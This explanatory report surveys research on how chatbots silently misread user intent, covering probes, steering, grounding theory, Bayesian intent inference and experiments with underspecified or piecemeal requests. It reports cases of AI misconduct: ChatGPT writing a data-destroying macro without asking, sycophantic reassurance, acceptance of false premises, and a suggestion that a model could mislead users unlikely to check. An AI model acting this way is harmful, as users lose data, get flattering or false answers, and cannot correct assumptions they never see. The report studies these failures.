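# Hidden Misreadings of the User in Conversational AI: How They Arise, What They Change and How They Can Be Detected

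## What it means for a chatbot to misread a user

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its replies with a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue a passage. Users seldom say everything they want, so each reply depends on an estimate of who the user is and what they want. That estimate is the model's *interpretation* of the user, whether or not any of it appears in the reply. A *misreading* is an interpretation that does not match the user's intent or circumstances.

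*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a misreading from real conversations with ChatGPT. A user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request did not make clear whether the macro should clear cells in particular columns or remove the whole row. Without asking which the user meant, ChatGPT supplied code that removed whole rows, which the user did not want, and there was no backup. The user ran it and came back surprised and annoyed that all of the data was gone.

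A request like this is *underspecified* because it doesn't settle choices that the right answer depends on. ChatGPT made an *implicit assumption* when it settled one of those choices without telling the user.

Words like "assumption" and "belief" are shorthand here and don't imply a mental state. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) likewise make no claim about inner cognitive states when they use "assumption" in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. Saying that a model assumes the user is a beginner means only that its replies, or the numbers inside it, change in much the same way as they would if the user had said so.

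### Intent and traits

The literal meaning of a message is what its words say. Its *communicative intent* is what the sender is trying to achieve by sending it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) separates the two with pairs of messages that end in the same words, presenting a birdhouse and adding that it works now. In one version, the sender first says that they don't usually share what they make but are proud of this one. In the other, the sender first asks for blunt criticism before publishing. The closing words have the same literal meaning in both, but a list of suggested improvements suits only the sender who asked for criticism.

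Neither version contains anything about the sender's age, income or nationality. A model can estimate such traits correctly and still misjudge what the user wants, for example by recognizing a middle-aged teacher in Leeds but taking her request for facts as a request for comfort. A user's purpose can also change during a conversation, while traits mostly stay the same. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work on how models adapt to their users dealt almost entirely with demographic traits, and they study intent instead.

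The distinction is not always clear. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single list of 13 attributes that includes continent, gender and education as well as the user's trust in AI and whether the user is seeking the truth.

### Revealed belief

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a model that answers with the rate for the euro has treated the user as French, although the user never said so. The example comes from Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They use the term *revealed belief* for an assumption about the user that shows in the model's replies to follow-up questions. Two observations support calling this an inference. The model's other answers fit the same assumption (asked for "the capital", it names Paris),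 and the answers change with the cue. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing instead, the model would have replied as if to someone in Japan.

To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues append different follow-up questions to the same conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence. A second language model reads each reply and picks the trait value it presupposes from a fixed list that includes "none of the above". Averaging over replies and list orderings gives a probability for each value.

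None of this depends on the facts about the user. If the person in the example is a Canadian on holiday, the revealed belief is still "French". Choi and colleagues intend this, because they want to find the estimate that drives the model's behaviour, whether or not it is accurate.

However, the follow-up question can itself supply the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked their test models, from Meta's Llama family, to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. When asked about the user's country, a model may default to the United States. Choi and colleagues therefore also ran the questions with no information about the user when building their main dataset, and kept only cases where the information made the right trait more probable than it was without it.

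Holmov and colleagues measure the model's beliefs about the user more directly. They show the model a conversation, ask it a multiple-choice question about the user, and record the probability it gives to each option. This yields a well-defined number for every trait, but the model's answer may not be the estimate that shapes its ordinary advice.

### Activations, probes, decoders and steering

Some of the evidence comes from inside the model. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The *user model* is the part of these activations that carries estimates about the user.

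In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, developers then adjust it, using example answers, human ratings and other methods, until it behaves as an assistant. Kwon could read the sender's intent from two models about equally well before and after post-training, which suggests that the models learn to estimate intent during pretraining.

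A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. The common linear form multiplies the activations **h** by a learned list of weights **v** and adds a constant b: score = **v** · **h** + b. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the model uses it.

Accuracy can also mislead because a conversation's wording may be enough to predict a user's traits. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a reanalysis in which a classifier given only the wording of a set of conversations predicted the users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status almost as well as published probes had. A probe's score means little without the *floor*, which is the score achieved from wording alone. The conversations were designed to display these traits, so the result does not show that the model lacked its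 own estimate of them.

A *decoder* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the approach. A researcher can ask a decoder which country the other model represents the user as living in, without listing the possible answers beforehand.

*Steering* means adding a chosen direction **v** to the activations **h** while the model writes its reply, giving **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. If **v** is the direction along which a probe's "wants reassurance" score rises, a positive α strengthens that estimate and a negative one weakens it. The prompt doesn't change, so any change in the reply comes from the intervention. But that change may not come from the intended estimate, because a direction can represent more than one thing.

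### Wrong, undetected and influential

In a hidden misreading, the chatbot interprets the user wrongly, the error goes unnoticed, and the interpretation changes the reply. Each of these three conditions needs a test that someone can carry out.

A model's interpretation of a user can be wrong only relative to something outside the model. For traits, that can be the user's own answers to a questionnaire. For intent, the cleanest standard comes from an experiment in which the researcher sets the purpose beforehand, as Kwon did with the birdhouse. Otherwise researchers rely on outside judges, who can also misread the user, or on what people say they expect from a chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues warn may differ from what they actually prefer. Some users have not decided what they want, so there is no intent to match. If the model silently makes a choice for them, it makes an implicit assumption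 but does not misread them.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, give a test for "undetected" that can be applied to a written record. They call a failure visible if the user responds by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration, repeating the request, asking pointedly for clarification or saying that something is wrong. An *invisible failure* has none of these signs. In one type they define, the "silent mismatch", the chatbot competently answers a question the user did not ask, and neither party remarks on it. This type is close to the subject of this report. Invisible failures also include factual errors that the user accepts, so counting invisible failures does not give the number of misreadings.

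As Potts and Sudhof's own categories show, some users stop writing with their problem unsolved. A user who saw the mistake and left produces the same transcript as one who never saw it, so the test establishes only that the user did not react.

To show that a chatbot's interpretation of a user influences its reply, a researcher has to change the interpretation, keep the request the same and see whether the reply changes. Holmov and colleagues do this inside the model. When they shifted a user's inferred income from middle to low, the travel recommendations moved toward cheaper options. When they shifted the inferred intent behind a harmful request, the model's tendency to refuse changed. Choi and colleagues require that any claimed readout of the user model agree with the model's later behaviour, and that altering the readout alter that behaviour, because a pattern in the activations can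 accompany a reply without causing it. Even a readout that passes both tests need not be the model's "true" representation of the user, which they say may not be well defined.

Each of these studies leaves some of the conditions open. Kwon knows the sender's purpose for certain but wrote the messages for the experiment, so no real user was there to notice or miss anything. Potts and Sudhof have real users and can look for their reactions, but they have to infer from the conversation what those users wanted. Holmov and colleagues show influence but deliberately keep no record of who the users really were, so their results cannot show how often the influential belief was mistaken.

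Calling a misreading "undetected" also requires saying who failed to detect it. The user is the obvious observer, but may notice the problem only later. The owner of the spreadsheet had no complaint until the macro ran. The developer has the logs and can sometimes see what the user missed. Sheahan used reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) to search past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and the models flagged some problems that the users appeared not to notice. But the developer often depends on the user. Sheahan notes that the mistake in the macro would have been hard to find if the user had not returned to explain it. A researcher with access to the model's activations may find an estimate of the user that never appears in the text. The leading commercial systems do not offer this access, which is partly why Kwon studied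 small, openly available models.

A misreading can also persist after the user has noticed it. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT gave the location of a different, weaker earthquake and repeated that answer although the user questioned it several times. The misreading shaped every reply, but it was not hidden from the user.

### Four cases

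An interpretation can be right or wrong, and it can shape the reply or fail to. The combinations look like this in practice:

| | Shapes the reply | Does not shape the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | A French user mentions the Eiffel Tower, asks for the dollar exchange rate and gets the rate for the euro. | A user proudly shares a birdhouse. A probe finds the wish for recognition in the activations, but the reply offers feedback. |
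| **Wrong** | A user wants to clear some cells in a spreadsheet and gets a macro that deletes whole rows. | A Canadian tourist whom the model takes for French asks how long to boil an egg. |

The birdhouse case is the least intuitive of these. Kwon's probe distinguished the two intents without error in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, even on phrasings absent from the probe's training data. On those phrasings, a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model held back unrequested feedback only 65 percent of the time. Three of the six models Kwon compared showed a clear gap of this kind, while the other three mostly gave the sender the recognition they wanted. These results come from one independent researcher's preprint and are based on messages written to a template, so they show that the case can occur but provide little evidence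 of how common it is.

Someone reading only the transcript would probably conclude that Qwen had mistaken the sender for a person who wanted criticism. The revealed-belief method would suggest the same, because it treats whatever the replies presuppose as the model's belief. Distinguishing a wrong estimate from a correct one that the model did not act on requires measuring the activations. The remedies differ, since a clarifying question helps a model that lacks information about the user more than one that already has it.

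Cheng and colleagues offer a second example of a model using a wrong estimate of the user. They study *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, feelings or framing, and trace part of it to models' estimates that users are seeking validation. Participants who imagined asking an AI system a question expected reassurance less often than participants who judged what someone asking another human the same question was seeking, but the models' estimates stayed close to the human-to-human pattern. The estimates were therefore wrong about what people in general expect from an AI system, but this doesn't establish what any particular user wanted.

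A wrong estimate of the user that doesn't affect one reply may still cause harm in a later one. If the tourist who asked about the egg then asks about exchange rates, the same estimate leads the chatbot to give a figure for the wrong currency. Follow-up questions can reveal such an estimate before it does any damage, whereas inspecting the reply about the egg cannot.

A correct estimate of the user also doesn't guarantee a good reply. Choi and colleagues point out that a model which tracks what a user knows could give incorrect answers to someone unlikely to check them, a harm that the accurate estimate makes possible. They suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse how the model adapted its reply. Behaviour that fails this test may be manipulative or unfair, but it is not a misreading if the model's estimate of the user was correct.

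## Theory: how intent is inferred beyond the words, and why an error can stay hidden

People often mean more than they say, and listeners usually work out the rest. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how they do it. He treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners can assume that the speaker is trying to contribute something useful, and he divided this assumption into maxims. Two that Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss in *Grounding in Communication* are Quantity (giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more) and Manner (which includes being brief).

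When the literal words would break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make the remark worth making. Suppose a guest asks whether there is any milk and the host answers that the corner shop is open until ten. The guest concludes that there is no milk in the house and that the shop sells it. Grice called this kind of meaning an *implicature*. The host never says it, so the guest can get it wrong.

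Kwon tested whether language models make inferences like the guest's. In this variant of the birdhouse messages, the sender never says what response they want, only that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or that it is going in their portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. A probe distinguished the two intents with 87 to 95 percent accuracy across six models. A classifier given only the words reached 65 percent, so vocabulary accounts for part of the result but probably not all of it.

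### Common ground

Grice's listener needs background knowledge, such as the fact that corner shops sell milk. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the idea of *common ground*, the information that people in a conversation presume they share. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to Grice's lectures.

Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Betty, who tells Fred and Barney by email that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each man separately, both know she is coming but neither knows that the other knows. If she sends one message addressed to both, her visit is common ground between them.

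A chatbot's unstated interpretation of a user is not common ground either. It affects the reply, but the user can't object to it without knowing what it is. The user also makes assumptions that the chatbot may not share. In Sheahan's macro case, the spreadsheet's owner may have thought it obvious that the rest of each row should be kept, as it would have been to a colleague who worked with the same file.

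### Grounding, and the steps a chatbot omits

The psychologists Clark and Brennan use the term *grounding* for the way people keep their common ground accurate. In grounding, the speaker and listener try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

In Clark and Brennan's account, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase the speaker says something, and in the acceptance phase the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, he had not succeeded in asking her the question until she showed that she had understood it, even though he had already said all the words.

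They argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, because a speaker who watched only for signs of trouble would too readily assume they had been understood. The evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", continued attention, or a reply that fits what came before. People take more care when details matter. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time. In another recording, an instructor explaining how to assemble a pump names a part and waits for an "okay" before saying where to put it.

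A chatbot often leaves out most of this, and in a text window it also can't see the user frown. In the macro case, a colleague might have asked "so the whole row goes?" before writing anything. ChatGPT skipped this check, so the only evidence of how it had understood the request was the code, which is little help to someone who can't read it.

The chatbot's evidence about the user is no better. A chatbot that treats the lack of a complaint as acceptance is using a standard that Clark and Brennan consider too low, so it will miss the failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible.

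The medium is part of the explanation. Clark and Brennan note that switching speakers takes more effort when people type than when they talk face to face, and that people respond to such effort by doing more in each turn. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, observes that people establish shared understanding in larger installments in email and letters than in speech. Long, complete replies therefore suit a typed conversation, but they also leave more room for a wrong choice that nobody has checked.

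### Can a system trained on text interpret anyone?

Some researchers deny that a language model grasps meaning at all, which would make it odd to say that it had misinterpreted someone. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case for this view in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions and communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to an intent i that someone can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e, which the listener does by combining the conventional meaning of the words with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

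A system trained only to predict text is given expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller argue that it therefore cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it is trained on. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, A and B. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept this because she assumes the writer meant something by it. The octopus fails only when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.

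Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got a useless answer. A current chatbot would give sensible advice, so the example no longer shows a practical limit. Their argument from the definition still stands, but it applies only to systems trained solely on text prediction. They accept that a model could learn meaning from other training data to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. The human ratings used in post-training contain some information about what people wanted from a reply, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to today's chatbots.

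In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, and doesn't depend on a link to objects. This is the *conceptual role* theory of meaning. For example, the concept of a postage stamp is fixed mostly by its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. No list of physical stamps could fix it, because people can imagine stamps that are microscopic, made of glass or tracked entirely online. Text contains evidence of these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Whether a model has acquired these concepts depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and can't be determined from its architecture or training data.

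They don't claim a complete match with human concepts. They say models still lack, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. A chatbot needs that knowledge to avoid misreading a user.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape the text it generates. His simplest demonstration uses an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and does not state that author's type.

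Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's internal state after five propositions identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89 percent of the generated text was A-type. The network had no stable beliefs of its own, but it had learned to infer the author's type and continue the text accordingly. Andreas stresses that the evidence from realistic models covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention. The task is also harder in a conversation, because the model has to estimate what one person wants and then write as someone else.

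"Wrong interpretation" means something different under each of the three positions. If Bender and Koller are right, a model trained only on text has no interpretation, so the phrase can only describe a reply that doesn't fit the user's intent. For Piantadosi and Hill, it could also describe the model's internal states, so a researcher would have to examine those. Andreas's account allows two separate errors, because a model can infer the wrong intention or infer the right one and fail to use it. Kwon's birdhouse result looks like the second error, since a probe found the wish for recognition but the reply offered feedback.

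Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could do so in some non-trivial sense. On all three accounts, a reply should serve the user's intent, but they differ on whether the model contains anything to compare with that intent. Researchers can test for mismatched replies without settling this dispute.

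### Intent as a probability

Andreas describes writing as a sequence in which a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention and then produces words that carry it out. A reader has to work backwards from the words to the intention. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to do this:

P(intent | message) = P(message | intent) × P(intent) / P(message)

The *prior*, P(intent), is how common the intent is before reading the message. The *likelihood*, P(message | intent), is how probable this wording is from someone with that intent. The *posterior*, P(intent | message), is how probable the intent is given the message. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior because P(message) is the same for every intent.

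Suppose a user writes, "I told my sister I can't host Christmas this year. Was that selfish?" The user might want reassurance or an honest assessment. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Reassurance | Honest assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of this wording | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Prior learned from talk between people | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood × prior | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| **Posterior** | **61%** | **39%** |
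| Prior for questions put to a chatbot | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood × prior | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| **Posterior** | **31%** | **69%** |

The wording slightly favours honest assessment in both cases. A model that learned its prior from conversations between people still selects reassurance, because people who ask each other this kind of question usually want comfort. With these likelihoods, reassurance is the more probable reading whenever its prior is above 60 percent. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar explanation for social sycophancy, based on their finding that people expect different things from an AI system than from another person.

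The user could correct the error by adding "be honest". If someone who wants an assessment is four times as likely to add those words as someone who wants reassurance, the posterior probability of reassurance falls from 61 to 28 percent. But the users whom the model misreads because of its wrong prior are those who take it for granted that people ask a machine for an objective answer, so they have little reason to add the words.

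Bayes' rule describes an ideal reader, and a neural network need not carry out this arithmetic or settle on a single intent. Andreas points out that a model starts generating text without a commitment to any set of beliefs. Each word it produces adds information about the supposed author and constrains the words that follow. A chatbot's reply could form in the same way. If it happens to open with "You weren't selfish at all", the rest will probably be consistent with that, so the reply can show no uncertainty even when the model's estimate of the user's intent was uncertain.

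### When a question is worth its cost

A chatbot that is unsure of the user's intent can ask. Let ε be the chance that its best guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong reply and q the cost of a question, including the user's time and irritation. Guessing costs εC on average. Asking costs q, provided that the answer settles the matter. The chatbot should therefore ask when

εC > q, or equivalently ε > q/C.

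If a chance ε′ of error would remain after the user answers, the condition becomes (ε − ε′)C > q.

In the macro example, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the user doesn't want to lose whole rows, restoring the data would take 120 minutes, and reading and answering a question takes one minute. Guessing would then lose the user 12 minutes on average and asking would take one, so ChatGPT should ask. It should ask even if the chance of error is only 1 percent. In the exchange-rate example, suppose a wrong currency loses the user one minute and a question takes half a minute. At a 10 percent chance of error, guessing loses less time on average than asking (0.1 minutes against 0.5). Asking saves time only when the chance of error exceeds 50 percent.

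Clark and Brennan's account of human conversation fits this rule. They hold that how fully people try to understand each other depends on their purposes, and that a fault is worse when it leads to a more serious failure. They also hold that people try to minimise their combined effort, so a listener who avoids asking a question but leaves the speaker with a long repair has not reduced the total.

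A wrong prior can also keep the model from asking what the user wants. In the Christmas example, the model calculates a 39 percent chance that reassurance is the wrong choice. If asking is half as bad as giving a wrong reply, the model should ask only when that chance is above 50 percent, so it guesses instead. With the prior that suits chatbot users, the chance is 69 percent, and the model would ask.

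Training can discourage questions too. In one common form of post-training, raters score alternative replies to the same message, and developers train the model to favor the kinds of replies that score well. Suppose raters give a correct guess 9 points, a wrong guess 3 and a clarifying question 4, because the question hasn't helped the user yet. If 40 percent of guesses are wrong, guessing earns an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 points, more than asking. Now suppose raters score the whole conversation instead and take off one point for the delay. A question followed by a correct reply then earns 8 points, more than guessing earns on average.

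Raters who didn't write the message can make this worse, because they have to guess its purpose too. If they make the same mistake as the model, they will give the wrong reply 9 points. Guessing isn't inevitable, since developers can choose to score whole conversations. How often models ask for clarification has to be measured by experiment.

### Premises the user takes for granted

Many messages contain *presuppositions*, which are claims that the user treats as given and doesn't put forward for discussion. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) explains this to its human raters with the question of whether Thomas has found out that Anna skipped school. The phrase "found out" presupposes that she did.

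Listeners often accept a presupposition without challenging it and adjust their beliefs to fit, which linguists call *accommodation*. This is usually sensible. If a colleague says she has to pick up her sister, nobody asks her to prove that she has one. *Contributing to Discourse*, a paper on how people build common ground, cites the philosopher David Lewis's observation that a conversation can create presuppositions as well as destroy them.

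Accommodation becomes a problem when the premise is false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested models on false political claims built into prompts. People accommodate plausible claims more readily, so the researchers chose blatantly false ones that they expected people to reject outright. The models still struggled to reject them, which is hard to excuse as ordinary conversational courtesy.

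Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer an explanation in *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance*. Epistemic vigilance means tracking how far to trust a source of information. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, language models respond by default as if the user were a reliable source, and prompting them to rely less on that assumption reduces sycophancy.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true before the user presupposes it. If the model assumes that users are 30 times as likely to presuppose such a claim when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to 77 percent. With a ratio of three to one, it rises only to 25 percent. A model can therefore know the relevant facts and still go along with a false premise because it trusts the user too much.

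How a user phrases a belief also affects how consistently models go along with it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) paired facts with different expressions of belief and found that some expressions swayed 16 open models more consistently than others. Larger models and those with instruction training followed the stated belief less.

A chatbot that accepts a user's false premise can misread the user's intent. A tenant might ask for a letter reclaiming a fee "now that the law has banned it" when there is no such ban. The tenant wants the letter, but would presumably also want to know that the law hasn't changed. A chatbot that assumes the tenant has checked will simply write the letter. Both then proceed as if the ban were real, and no disagreement arises that might prompt either of them to check.

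### Two interpretations, one reply

A reply that fits the user's request can still rest on a misreading. Suppose someone asks for a plan to start running again. They may have lost the habit, or they may be recovering from a knee injury. Either way, a sensible first week has short, slow runs and plenty of walking, so an injured runner would have no reason to object even if the chatbot had assumed a lost habit. The misreading shows only a few turns later, when the runner asks for week five and the chatbot suggests hill sprints, which could strain the knee.

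By Bayes' rule, a reply is evidence of the chatbot's interpretation only if it is more probable under one interpretation than under another. The first week's plan is about equally probable under both, so it is almost no evidence of which one the chatbot holds. Clark and Brennan treat a fitting next turn as ordinarily excellent evidence of understanding, but here the user gets a fitting turn and the misunderstanding remains. Bender and Koller's octopus goes undetected because of the same ambiguity, since its small talk gives A no reason for suspicion until she needs help with the bear.

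Even when a different interpretation would have changed the reply, the user may not notice the misreading, because they see only the reply they got. Someone who asked about Christmas and received warm reassurance can't compare it with the franker answer they would have received under the other interpretation. The reassurance may seem complete and contain nothing false.

The runner could have exposed the chatbot's assumption earlier by asking a follow-up question, or by resending the request with the injury added and comparing the two plans. Users have little reason to do either unless they already suspect a misreading, but an experimenter can do both routinely.

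## Tests in which the experimenter knows what the user wants

An experimenter can detect misreadings by deciding beforehand what the user wants, writing a message that conveys it only indirectly or in part, and checking whether the model's reply fits that intent. The model can work out the intent, ask about it or guess. Kwon's birdhouse messages follow this design, and other researchers have applied it to indirect answers, planning puzzles and long simulated conversations.

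Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understand implicatures in *Large Language Models Are Not Zero-Shot Communicators* (2022). They gave models short exchanges in which one person answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. In one, someone is asked whether they left fingerprints and replies that they wore gloves. The model had to say whether the reply meant yes or no. Most models scored close to chance. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better, though not as well as people.

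Those models are several generations old. Kwon's probe results on the birthday-present and portfolio messages suggest that even small open models can now draw such inferences, but they don't show that the models use these inferences in their replies.

A careful listener could work out the answer from the remark about gloves, so a wrong answer is a failure of inference. But nobody could be sure from the request for a spreadsheet macro whether the user wanted whole rows deleted. A test that leaves out such information can also measure whether the model asks for it.

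### Goals the user left out

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, study users who leave out part of their goal because they are mistaken about what the system knows or can do. In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. It followed the request as written, but the customer also cared about the date and the card.

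To test this at scale, they used planning puzzles in which a robot has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a set of goals. Each puzzle began with two to six goals, which served as the human's true intent. The researchers randomly deleted one to five of these from the robot's copy. They also added a few false facts to the human's picture of the starting situation, so that the human's plan would not work in the robot's world. A language model then received the rules, both versions of the starting situation, the robot's shortened list of goals and the human's plan, and had to name everything the human wanted.

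In a block-stacking puzzle, for instance, the robot might know only that block 5 should end up on block 1. The human also wants block 3 on block 4, and wants the robot to finish holding block 2. The human's plan contains moves that serve these goals, so it offers clues to the ones the robot doesn't know. But the plan doesn't show which of its results the human wants and which are side effects.

None of the models asked a question. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in an ordinary chat, because both versions of the prompt told them to give a final answer in a set format.

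In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which had the list of true goals, played the human and answered the questions. The table shows the share of hidden goals that two models found with and without these answers. The final prompt was otherwise worded the same way in both cases.

| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
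|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Childsnack (preparing snacks) | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellite (taking images) | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

These were Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, two open models of moderate size. A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, found 33 percent of the hidden goals in the block puzzles without questions, but completed too few of the others for a fair comparison. A Llama model rarely finished. Finding most of the hidden goals was much easier than getting the whole set right. Without questions, Qwen named every hidden goal and added no false ones in 15 to 56 percent of puzzles, depending on the type, and Gemma did so in 8 to 32 percent.

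Asking helped Gemma on all five types of puzzle, but it helped Qwen on only one. Part of the reason may be the quality of the answers. The model playing the human sometimes made false statements, such as that the robot's list of goals was complete. At other times it listed the true goals, which left nothing to infer. After getting answers, Qwen added goals the human didn't have in 36 percent of its responses on average, up from 11 percent. By the ask-or-guess rule, questions were worth little to Qwen because it was still likely to be wrong after the answers.

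### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when people give a chatbot the details of a request over several messages, as they often do. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together carried the same information. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

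One of the instructions is a school arithmetic problem about a boy, Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to reach 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the rate, the target of 60 and the melting in separate messages. If the melting comes last, a model that answers before that message will get three hours.

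GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw the whole instruction, chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, and revealed no more than one piece per turn. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming. The model could ask a question, discuss the problem, offer several conditional answers or commit to one. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so an early mistake did not count against a model that later corrected it.

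Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39 percent from those for the complete instruction. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 92 to 71 on the arithmetic problems and from 93 to 46 on writing database queries. The two models that reasoned at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made the results much less reliable.

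This test gives better evidence about asking questions than the planning puzzles do, because the models were free to ask them. When the task was to write a database query or a command for another program, they usually attempted a full answer after the first message. On arithmetic and Python programming, the timing of the first answer varied enough for a comparison. Conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model first committed to an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth.

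Laban and Hayashi suggest that a model that answers early fills the gaps with its own assumptions and later fails to discard them. The length of the answers fits this explanation. On three of the four tasks they examined, answers grew with each new attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27 percent longer, possibly because the models had kept code for requirements that nobody had stated. The comparison of early and late answers is weaker evidence because the timing was left to the models, and the problems they answered early may also have been harder in other ways.

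### Misreading or lack of skill

A model that says Jay needs three hours may have assumed that snowballs don't melt, or it may be bad at arithmetic. To tell these explanations apart, Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in a single message. The models kept 95 percent of their original scores, so they could do most of the tasks, and splitting the instructions had lost little information.

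The variation between runs is also evidence against lack of skill as the explanation. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times per model. When the instruction arrived in pieces, near-best scores, taken at the 90th percentile, fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. The same model could succeed on one run and fail on another with the same instruction. One would expect this if the result depended on which assumption the model happened to make early on.

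Yet a model can also fail by losing track of a long conversation rather than by misreading what the user wants. In the summarizing task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20 percent of the models' citations were to documents from the latest message, and 8 percent each were to documents from the second and third messages. The models appear to have neglected material from the middle of the conversation.

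A further experiment removed the need to remember. At the end of the split conversation, the user restated every piece in one message and the model got a final attempt. GPT-4o's average scores on four tasks were:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all restated | 76.6 |

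Restating the pieces recovered about half of the loss, but the model still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list without an earlier conversation. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, must have interfered, since the last message contained every piece and forgetting can't easily explain the gap. This is the study's strongest evidence that early assumptions persist, although the experiment didn't test the wrong answers separately from the rest of the conversation.

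Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, go further and argue that misread intent is the main cause. They divide the chance of a given reply R in a conversation C into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum runs over the possible intents I. The term P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a task once the intent is settled, and P(I | C) describes how it infers the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that when an instruction arrives in pieces, P(R | I) stays roughly the same and the loss comes from P(I | C).

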